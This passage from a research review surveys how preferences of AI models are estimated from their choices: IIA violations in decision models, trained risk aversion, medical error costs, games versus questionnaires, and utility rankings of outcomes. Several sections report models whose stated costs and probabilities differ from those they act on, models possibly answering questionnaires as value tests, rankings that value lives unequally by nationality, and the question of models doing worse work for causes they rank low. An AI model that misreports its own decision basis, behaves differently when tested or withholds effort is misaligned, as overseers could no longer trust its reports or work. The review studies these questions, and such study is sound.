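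The estimated risk aversion, or trade-off between risk and return, didn't depend much on which pairs Buchanan and Foster used, but the scale, κ, varied much more. They compared the pairs their algorithm selected with pairs drawn at random from the same grid. Risk aversion changed by 12% or less in every open model, while κ rose in all seven, by between 7% and 47%.

Changing the wording had a larger effect on some models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated risk aversion was 0.0091 with the usual prompt, 0.0058 with a reworded one and 0.00015 when a compact table replaced the sentences. Gemma 4's estimates stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Letting a model reason first also changed the estimate, from 0.0114 to 0.0065 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.0079 to 0.0097 for Gemma 2 9B.

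### Training a known risk attitude into a model

Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B towards chosen values of risk aversion. These versions are a useful check on the estimator because nobody knows the true risk aversion of an ordinary language model. For each training menu, they used their formula to calculate what the gap between the two answers' scores should be at the target value. They then adjusted the model's weights to bring its actual gap closer to that number.

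On new menus, the estimate was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but going by their own standard errors, both lie just outside. The gaps between estimate and target are tiny compared with the differences between the twelve models.

The result shows that the estimator works when a language model follows the logit formula. The test is much like a simulation that generates choices from that formula, because training pushed the model towards the rule that the regression assumes.

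Success on pairs also doesn't show that IIA holds. In an earlier version of the training, the estimate for the lower target was again about 0.0001 and the formula explained 99.97% of the variation in the score gaps, but the IIA score was only 0.355. It rose to 0.948 after Buchanan and Foster revised the training. Their changes included adding menus with an inferior third portfolio and penalizing any change in the odds between the other two.

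A larger scale lowered the score again. Three versions with the same target for risk aversion but scales of 1, 2 and 4 had IIA scores of 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496.

### A preregistered test of Jev

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested Jev in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026). Jev is a commercial decision model that reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing anything. They reported on 299,463 calls to version 1.13.0, and had fixed their hypotheses, test items and analysis code before the first measurement.

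Jev had to match customer messages to one of many possible requests, or news stories to topics. These tasks have right answers, so the probabilities reflect how Jev classifies text and aren't evidence of its preferences. But a conditional logit would model these choices the same way it models preferences, and the same test applies of whether an extra option changes the odds between the others.

For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label to which Jev gave the highest probability. Rajput and colleagues measured the log-odds of A against B with only these two options, and again with a third added. They presented the options in every order to balance their positions. Their main analysis covers the 647 texts for which both A and B had a probability of at least 5%.

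Jev's answers vary slightly between identical calls, so even an option with no effect would seem to shift the odds. The researchers therefore measured every set of options twice. If n₂ and n₃ are the differences between the repeats with two and three options, they estimated the squared systematic shift as the average of

(observed shift)² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2

The subtracted term is, on average, what noise alone would contribute.

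Every kind of added option changed the odds. On the two sets of customer messages, the typical shift in log-odds was 0.20 to 0.23 for an unrelated news topic, although Jev gave that topic at most 0.1% of the probability. The shift was 0.24 to 0.32 for a label similar to A or B, and 0.43 to 0.52 for a paraphrase of B. A shift of 0.3 would change a probability of 70% to 63% or 76%, depending on its direction.

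The top choice was more stable. Across all the banking messages, including those with an obvious answer, adding an option other than the paraphrase changed the top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, while adding the paraphrase changed it in about 15%.

The shift grew with the length of the list. When the list was padded with unrelated labels, the shift was 0.26 for four options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. A shift of 1.02 could turn a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%. Labels from the same subject area had a smaller effect, reaching 0.80.

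Asking up to 128 other questions in the same call, however, changed the average probability of A by less than 0.0006. Jev's estimates therefore depend on the options in the question rather than the amount of other text in the request.

### What happens when a paraphrase joins the menu

The paraphrase tested two theories of choice against each other. Under Luce's rule, which has the same form as the conditional logit, adding a paraphrase of B would add a third option as strong as B and lower the probability of choosing both A and B.

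In elimination by aspects, a theory that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1972, the chooser picks a feature, discards every option without it, and repeats this until one option is left. No feature separates B from its paraphrase, so they are kept or discarded together. A should therefore keep its probability, while B and its paraphrase split the probability that B had before. Likewise, one would expect the share of people who drive to stay the same when the second bus arrives.

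The table compares the two predictions with the average results for 547 texts, with the paraphrase last on the list.

| | Correct label (A) | Wrong label (B) | Paraphrase of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 66% | 34% | – |
| Luce's rule predicts | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Observed | 64% | 24% | 12% |

The correct label kept almost all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the probability it shared with B, not half. Rajput and colleagues had set criteria for each theory in advance, and the result met neither.

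A nested logit that groups B with its paraphrase can reproduce these averages, with a similarity index of about 0.83. This isn't strong support for nested logit, since the model has two free parameters here and only two independent numbers to match. It also can't explain why an unrelated news topic changes the odds between A and B, since putting the topic in its own group leaves those odds unchanged in the model.

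### Scoring each option separately

One way to stop options from influencing one another is to ask about each separately. Rajput and colleagues did this with yes-or-no questions to Jev. Adding other options then changed the ratio between two options' scores by 2% or less. But choosing the highest-scoring option was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than when Jev was given all the options together. With 128 options, accuracy was 69% with separate questions and 85% with the options together.

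They also ran two other models on the texts where both A and B were plausible. One, Kev-4B, scores each option without the others in its input and then converts the scores into probabilities. The other, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, is an ordinary language model and had all the options in its prompt.

| | Kev-4B | Jev 1.13.0 | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it scores an option | Before seeing the others | With the full list | With the full list in the prompt |
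| Shift in log-odds from one added option | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.20 to 0.56 | 0.70 to 1.10 |
| Accuracy with 2 options | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| Accuracy with 255 options, unrelated padding | 58% | 63% | 50% |

Qwen3.5-4B-Base is the closest of the three to a language model picking from a menu, and it had by far the largest shifts. Kev-4B satisfied IIA almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell most as the list grew, because every irrelevant label gets some of the probability. Satisfying IIA makes a model's preferences easier to estimate, but it doesn't make its choices better, since a sensible chooser should notice when two options mean the same thing.

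The loss of accuracy may be specific to Jev. In *Joint or Per-Option?*, Stekel (2026) trained small models with 32 million parameters to read options either together or one at a time. After the same number of training steps, those that read them one at a time scored 5.8 points higher on a scale that corrects for guessing. They did better only if they started from a model already trained to judge one candidate at a time, and they needed 5 to 13 times as many passes through the network.

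Neither result solves the analyst's problem if the system will choose from whole menus in practice. Separate scores measure how a model judges each option alone, and the model may choose differently when it sees the options side by side.

### The same pattern in another decision model

In November 2026, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R repeated the test in *Rigel-Ladon* on Laya, a decision model with public weights. Laya's design makes the source of the dependence easy to see. The model reads the question, all the options and the text together. Another component then lets the options' internal representations influence one another before Laya computes a score for each option and, as the last step, applies softmax.

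Khan and colleagues used artificial support tickets and staff requests to test the released model and a version they had trained further. They built each longer menu by adding options to a shorter one. Each time the menu doubled, the gap between the scores of the correct label and a fixed wrong one grew by 0.24 to 2.07. The larger figures overstate the effect on the probabilities, because the software divides the further-trained model's scores by 5 before applying softmax. After that division, the log-odds between the two labels grow by at most about 0.4 per doubling for that model.

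They also asked Laya to choose between the correct label and each wrong one in separate pairs, and counted how often the correct label won every pair. This share came within 4.7 percentage points of Laya's accuracy on the full menu, which had 12 or 24 options. But when they combined the odds from the pairs into a probability for the correct label, the result differed from the actual probability by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. As with the portfolios, the pairs predicted which option the model would choose much better than how strongly it would prefer that option.

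### Varying the menus

To find out whether menu dependence affects an estimate, the analyst has to vary the number and the kind of options. If a model's coefficient for risk is −1 on menus of two options and −3 on menus of ten, a regression on both together gives a value in between that depends on how many menus of each size the data include. The analyst can detect the difference by adding to the regression the product of risk and an indicator for menus of ten.

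The test should also compare the other coefficients across menu lengths. If the coefficient for return also triples on the longer menus, only the scale has changed, and the model trades risk against return as before. If the return coefficient stays the same, that trade-off depends on the length of the menu.

The developer can test whether an option, such as asking a human, changes the coefficients by including it on a random half of the menus and comparing the coefficients from the two halves.

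Another approach changes how the system chooses. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure called Runoff, which scores each option alone and keeps a few leading candidates. It then shows the model only these candidates, in different orders so that each appears in every position once, and averages the results. Shuffling the options changed 18.6% of the answers from Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B when the models answered from a single list, but none when they used Runoff.

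Huang and colleagues tested the effect of reordering the options, but not of adding one. Options that don't reach the shortlist can't affect the odds between those that do, as long as the shortlist stays the same. But Runoff keeps at least three candidates, so a third option added to a pair would always make the shortlist and could shift the odds. Coefficients from Runoff would also describe the model and the procedure together, so they are useful only if the developer deploys both together.

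### Choice models with context effects

The analyst can also let an option's utility depend on the rest of the menu. McFadden's universal logit replaces the fixed utility of option j with uⱼ(S), where S is the menu. It can fit any pattern of choice probabilities, because uⱼ(S) can be the logarithm of the probability of choosing j from S. For the same reason, it predicts nothing about new menus unless the analyst restricts uⱼ(S).

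*DeepHalo*, a neural network model by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, restricts it by splitting the utility into parts:

uⱼ(S) = (utility of j alone) + (effects of each other option) + (effects of each pair of other options) + …

The analyst chooses how many parts to include. A model with only the first part has IIA, and adding the second lets each option make every other more or less attractive.

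Even choices from every possible menu don't reveal all these effects, because softmax depends only on differences between utilities. If an extra option raises the utilities of two others equally, the odds between them don't change. We can estimate only how much it raises one relative to the other. Zhang and colleagues use an invented market for soft drinks as an example. Coke and 7-Up each get 50% when they are the only options. When Pepsi is added, it gets 49%, Coke 1% and 7-Up 50%. The log-odds of Coke against 7-Up go from 0 to ln(0.01/0.50) = −3.9, so Pepsi lowers Coke's utility by 3.9 relative to 7-Up's.

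Zhang and colleagues tested their model on people's real choices. For trips in London, its average negative log-likelihood on new data was 0.643, compared with 0.864 for the plain logit (lower is better). RUMnet, a neural network whose utilities don't depend on the menu, scored 0.683, which is about four fifths of the improvement, so most of the gain doesn't come from context effects. For hotel bookings, a simple neural network without context effects achieved about half of the improvement.

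An analyst should therefore check for curved effects and missing interactions between attributes before concluding that the menu matters. For shopping trips in San Francisco, a model with only pairwise effects fitted almost as well as one that included every higher-order effect. If language models are similar, an analyst may need only a few extra terms. But these experiments used human choices, and language models may depend on the menu in more complicated ways.

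### Conclusions that survive a violation

When researchers assign an attribute at random, they can estimate its average effect on choices without assuming IIA, but the estimate applies to menus drawn in the same way. A report should therefore say, for example, "on menus of eight products drawn from this pool, the badge raised the average purchase share by this much". Readers who expect different menus can then see that the figure may not apply, or reweight the results if the experiment included menus like theirs.

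Clear rankings also usually stay the same when the other options on the menu change. If a model favors one option by a wide margin, a shift of 0.2 or even 1 in the log-odds won't reverse the choice. But a ranking based on a probability of 55% needs to be tested on other menus.

If the menu changes only the scale of the coefficients, their ratios stay the same. The stable estimates of risk aversion on random pairs suggest that this is sometimes roughly true. But Buchanan and Foster did not estimate risk aversion from menus of three, so it is unknown whether adding the third portfolio changes the ratio.

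If IIA fails, predicted probabilities on new kinds of menus are unreliable, and so are comparisons of how decisive two models are when the models were given different menus. The analyst also can't drop some of the listed options from the data and fit the rest as if they were the whole menu, because McFadden's sampling theorem, which would justify this, requires the logit to hold. Dropping options is seldom necessary with a language model, since the regression can include every option on any menu short enough for the model to read.

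## Whether estimated preferences predict other behavior

An analyst who fits a conditional logit to an AI model's choices might make any of three claims. The weakest is that the coefficients predict the model's choices from new menus of the same kind. Kireyev's estimates from pairs of hotels, for example, partly predicted choices from lists of five. A stronger claim is that the coefficients predict what the model does in other tasks, such as how it plays a game or how well it writes an essay. The strongest is that they identify a goal inside the model that causes all this behavior. A good fit to the original choices is at best weak evidence for the two stronger claims.

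### The costs behind a diagnosis

In a May 2026 study of medical decisions, Yamin and colleagues estimated how GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout weigh different errors. Two of the four tasks used real patient records, one for structural heart disease and one for diabetes. The other two used children's cases, one about fever and one about infant crying, based on probabilities that clinicians specified.

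For each case, the model estimated the probability p that the patient had the condition. In a separate session, it saw the same case and either diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. The expected cost of each option is

diagnosing the condition: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

ruling it out: p × cost of a missed illness

deferring: cost of deferring

These are the scores in a conditional logit when given a minus sign. Yamin and colleagues estimated the ratios between the three costs by maximum likelihood.

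The analyst needs p, the probability the model assigns to illness, because the same choice fits different preferences under different beliefs. Leaving noise aside, a model diagnoses an illness instead of ruling it out only if doing so has the lower expected loss, so it must weight a missed illness more than (1 − p)/p times as heavily as a false alarm. If p is 20%, that means more than four times as heavily. If p is 60%, the model could weight the two errors equally and still make the same diagnosis.

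Buchanan and Foster's portfolio menus mostly avoid this problem because they state the risk and return of each option. The problem arises whenever a model has to predict the outcomes of its options itself, as an agent usually does.

### Whether the reported probability is the one the model acts on

A model's stated estimate of how likely something is may have little to do with what it does next. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same medical tasks, proposed two ways to test for a connection.

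One test is whether the decisions contain information that the reported probability lacks. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses some of them as ill. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model's decisions used information missing from its reported probabilities. The other test is whether, as the reported probability rises, the model shifts towards the actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. Both requirements apply to the conditional logit and to a much wider class of roughly rational choosers, whatever weights they assign to errors.

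The models' decisions contained information about the diagnosis that their reported probabilities did not, so those probabilities were imperfect summaries of what the models acted on. The gap was small for the strongest models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly found that models' decisions about whether to attempt a task were approximately rational given their own estimates of their chances of success.

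Passing both tests doesn't show that the reported probability is the right one to use. Suppose a model always acts on odds three times as high as those it reports. When it reports 25%, which is odds of one to three, it acts as if the probability were 50%. If it weights missed illnesses and false alarms equally, it will start diagnosing illness at a reported 25%, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that it weights a missed illness three times as heavily as a false alarm. The reports pass both tests because they rise and fall with the probabilities the model acts on and contain the same information.

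Yamin and colleagues checked how much random errors in the reports matter. Adding noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the fitted cost ratios by at most 2.5% for the ordinary prompt, and averaging five reports per case changed them by less than 2%. These checks suggest that noise has little effect on the ratios, but they can't detect a constant distortion like the one in the example.

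The stakes can also affect the probability a model reports, although a rational agent's estimate of whether a patient is ill shouldn't depend on the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. When the question about probability also stated how bad each error would be, Llama-4 Scout's answers typically changed by 0.22, about twice as much as between repetitions of the ordinary question.

### What models report about their own costs

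Yamin and colleagues also asked the models directly what cost they would assign to each error, once for the task in general and once for particular patients. They then found the lowest-cost option for each patient under the reported costs and under the fitted ones, and counted how often the model had chosen each.

| Model | Reported costs, task in general | Reported costs, particular patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
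|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs match the decisions better than the reported costs for every model, although for Llama-4 Scout they beat the patient-specific reports by only one percentage point. The models tended to overstate how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. A developer who wants to know how a model trades off these errors should therefore look at its decisions rather than rely on its description of them.

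The comparison somewhat favors the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues estimated them from the same decisions they tested them on. But estimating only three costs leaves little room for overfitting, so this advantage can't explain a gap as large as the one for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

A high match rate can also be uninformative. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the diabetes task, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of decisions and the reported costs matched none. One would expect this if the model gave nearly the same answer every time, for instance by always deferring. If it always deferred, a deferral cost near zero would predict every decision correctly, but so would assuming that it always defers. The scores would be easier to interpret if they were shown alongside how often each model made its most common decision.

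### Predicting the effect of a new prompt

If the fitted costs and beliefs describe how a model decides, an analyst should be able to predict how its decisions change when a prompt changes one of them. Yamin and colleagues tested this by telling the models which costs to use. They calculated how much the total cost of the decisions would fall if a model adopted the stated costs and kept its beliefs, and compared this with the actual reduction.

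The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was 0.56, so the predictions were informative but left most of the variation unexplained. The models often failed to adopt the costs they were given. DeepSeek R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction, Llama-4 Scout to overshoot, and GPT-5 with high reasoning to end up close to the target.

When Yamin and colleagues instead used costs fitted to the decisions made after the prompt, the correlation rose to 0.91. These costs were fitted to the same decisions they were supposed to explain, so this isn't a forecast. But it suggests that the models were still trading off costs roughly as the formula describes, with different costs from the ones in the prompt.

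If a model's costs are a stable preference, an analyst can predict how much correcting its beliefs should improve its decisions. These predictions failed when the prompt supplied a better probability, with a correlation of −0.26 between the predicted and actual improvements. The fitted costs had changed along with the beliefs, because the models defer less when the prompt states a probability. Refitting the costs after the prompt raised the correlation to 0.75.

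This is a problem even for the modest claim about new menus. The patients and the three options were the same as before, but adding one sentence about the probability of illness made the old coefficients poor predictors.

### Questionnaires and games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tested whether the preferences of Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B carry over between quite different tasks. Each model answered fifteen sets of questions, most adapted from experiments on people, about how to divide money or how much to pay for an environmental benefit. Each also played three games against a scripted partner whose strategy was given in the prompt.

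In the public goods game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the two players together. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept unless their joint contribution reaches a threshold. In the common-pool dilemma, the players draw on a shared resource that can collapse. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and in each round the model chose a number from 0 to 10.

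Abels and colleagues assumed that a model values a weighted sum of its own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between them and the effect on the environment. They built their choice rule around a conditional logit over the eleven possible numbers. They added a tendency to repeat the previous move, occasional random choices, and two ways of giving too little weight to later rounds. Without these additions, a model that fails to plan ahead might appear selfish in the regression.

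With no instructions about what to value, all three models gave their own and their partner's earnings about equal weight in the questionnaires. In the games, they gave their partner's earnings a weight close to zero, and usually gave the environment much less weight than in the questionnaires.

A difference of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose a player gets back 0.4 of each token it contributes, for a net loss of 0.6, and its partner gets 0.8. A player that values both payoffs equally should contribute all ten tokens, and one that ignores its partner's payoff should contribute none.

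Abels and colleagues used the weights from the questionnaires to predict the last round of each game, where planning ahead can't matter. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than the weights predicted. A failure to think about later rounds therefore doesn't fully explain the difference.

The word "game", or the presence of an opponent, may lead a model to play for its own score. A model could also recognize a questionnaire as a test of its values and answer accordingly. The experiment can't separate these explanations because each game had only one description. Whatever the cause, an analyst who had only the questionnaires would have expected the models to play more generously.

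Preferences carried over better from one game to another. Abels and colleagues gave the models 23 different personas with specified priorities, estimated the weights and habits of play in one game, and used them unchanged to predict choices in another. These estimates usually predicted the chosen number at least as well as assuming that the player follows its persona's priorities perfectly. The exceptions were predictions of the common-pool dilemma for Qwen, and predictions of the public goods game from the common-pool dilemma for Muse. For all three models, estimates from the collective-risk dilemma predicted the other games best.

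This is evidence that a fitted model can predict behavior in a new setting, but perfect play is a weak baseline. The predictions also used the estimated habits, such as repeating the previous move, so we can't tell how much of their success came from the preferences. A better baseline would combine the persona's stated priorities with the habits estimated from the other game.

The personas also make the preferences look more stable, because the prompt for every game includes the same instruction. Even so, the exact weights varied, and broad priorities were much more consistent across tasks than the trade-offs between them. A persona that should care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. One that should care only about material payoffs had a material weight of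 0.98 in the games but 0.63 in the questionnaires.

### Ranking five hundred outcomes

The most widely discussed estimates of AI preferences come from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many sizes of Llama and Qwen. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact. They showed each pair in both orders and usually asked ten times.

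They fitted a Thurstonian model, which is a random utility model with normal instead of Gumbel noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and its own variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. If the variance of y is 3.5 instead, it picks x only 69% of the time. When all the variances are equal, the results are close to those of a conditional logit with a separate constant for each outcome.

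The choices of larger models fitted a single ranking better. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in less than 1% of cases. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, changed the option labels, or put the questions after long passages of code.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. To compare quantities, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

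utility of N units = a ln N + b

to outcomes such as saving N lives in a given country. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about later experiments, reports similar patterns in newer models, which ranked people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims above Christians.

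The order of such a ranking is more reliable than the exchange rate. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is exp(difference in b / a). With a = 0.3, a difference of 0.7 in b gives a rate of about 10, and with a = 0.6 it gives about 3. If the number of lives has little effect on a model's choices, a is small and nationality will seem to matter enormously. Estimates of willingness to pay are inflated in the same way when price has little effect on a hotel-booking model's choices.

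The evidence for the modest claim is good here, but only for outcomes the model was fitted to. A Thurstonian model of this kind gives each outcome its own utility and uses no attributes, so it can predict choices in new pairs of those outcomes but not choices involving an outcome outside the original 500. A regression on attributes can predict those choices too, though perhaps not accurately.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities predict more than answers to forced choices. They asked each model open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The utilities can therefore also predict open-ended answers, but these answers are still stated preferences about hypothetical outcomes.

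### Whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly

If a model really wanted an outcome, one might expect it to make an effort to achieve it. In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

They first estimated each model's ranking with the same Thurstonian method, separately for religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case, so the models' choices closely followed the estimated rankings.

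Zhou and Ackerman then set the models four writing tasks: an essay, a grant proposal abstract, a technical incident report, and a translation from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better, seeing each pair in both orders but not the promised outcomes. The table shows how often they favored the text from the first prompt in each comparison, excluding ties.

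| Comparison | Share favoring the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Request for special effort or no such request | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

Promising a highly ranked outcome did not lead to reliably better work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Asking for special effort improved the work in 25 of them, so the models could write better and the judges could notice the difference.

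Larger differences in utility didn't help either, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before writing essays also made no difference. The upper end of the confidence interval for the main comparison is 53.6%, so any average effect in these tasks is small.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the standard method doesn't find desires that motivate a model the way similar preferences would motivate an animal. This seems right for the outcomes and writing tasks they studied. It counts against inferring from a model's orderly ranking that the model pursues what it ranks highly.

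The result is weaker evidence that models have no preferences at all. Developers train language models to be helpful whatever the request, much as a conscientious translator may work equally hard for a charity she loves and one she doesn't care about. In three of the four groups, every outcome involved saving human or animal lives, so the model had a reason to do well even for an outcome it ranked low.

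When a win would have funded something harmful, the models wrote worse texts, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed the refusals. So the consequences of a model's success can affect how well it works. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, and used the same kind of cause for every model. They treat the effect as a response to an external cue, but a defender of utility rankings could argue that the models rank these outcomes far below anything in the bottom third of the lists. Placing the harmful causes on the same utility scale and checking whether quality falls steadily as utility falls would help settle this.

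### Advice follows the rankings more than effort does

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different behavior. Mazeika and colleagues found that a ranking predicts what a model says when it has to choose an outcome, while Zhou and Ackerman found that it doesn't predict how well the model does a job when the outcome is already fixed.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured both the preferences and the other behavior of five leading models. They ranked 72 entities by asking each model which of two it preferred, then tested the model's behavior in separate sessions. They don't name the models, so readers can't match the estimates to particular versions.

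When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' advice closely followed the ranking, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

When the models answered reading questions to win a donation for an entity, two were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, two showed no clear relationship and one showed a weak tendency in the opposite direction. On longer tasks that required the model to act as an agent, Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference.

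The near-perfect correlation for advice is not very surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question with the same two options. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are better evidence that the rankings predict action, because refusing wasn't an option in the original menus.

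A model's advice matters in practice even if the model doesn't want anything. A user who asks where to give money gets an answer tilted towards the entities the model ranks highly, and may not know it. There is much weaker evidence that the ranking affects effort, and the worry that a model will secretly do worse work for causes it ranks low depends on that.

### What it would take to find a goal

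None of these regressions can show by itself that a model has an internal goal. Yamin and colleagues say this about their own method, which describes behavior rather than the mechanism that produces it. Even when Buchanan and Foster recovered the known level of risk aversion they had trained into a model, they recovered only a rule for choosing portfolios.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes the interpretationist view, which it takes from Goldstein and Lederman. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. A claim about inner goals is then a claim about prediction, and a demanding one, because a desire to save lives in one country rather than another should help predict more than answers to questions about lives. By this standard, the null result for effort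 counts directly against attributing the desire, although the results for advice count somewhat in favor.

If a goal is instead an internal state that causes behavior, researchers have to look inside the model. As a step toward this, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices.

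A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it in its decisions. A network trained on a lot of human writing probably represents how desirable people consider each outcome, and it might use that representation only when asked for its preference.

Mazeika and colleagues also changed the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B by training it to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. When it could answer freely, it named its highest-ranked option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before training, so the new ranking still had some connection to its free answers. Training on the answers changes many parts of the model at once, so it doesn't identify which internal state was responsible.

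A more direct experiment would change only the activity that a probe decodes as utility, raising it for one outcome, and then measure several kinds of behavior. If the model's menu choices, donation advice and quality of work all shifted in favor of that outcome, there would be a good case for calling the state a goal. If only its answers to "which would you prefer?" changed, the probe would have found the part of the model that produces those answers.
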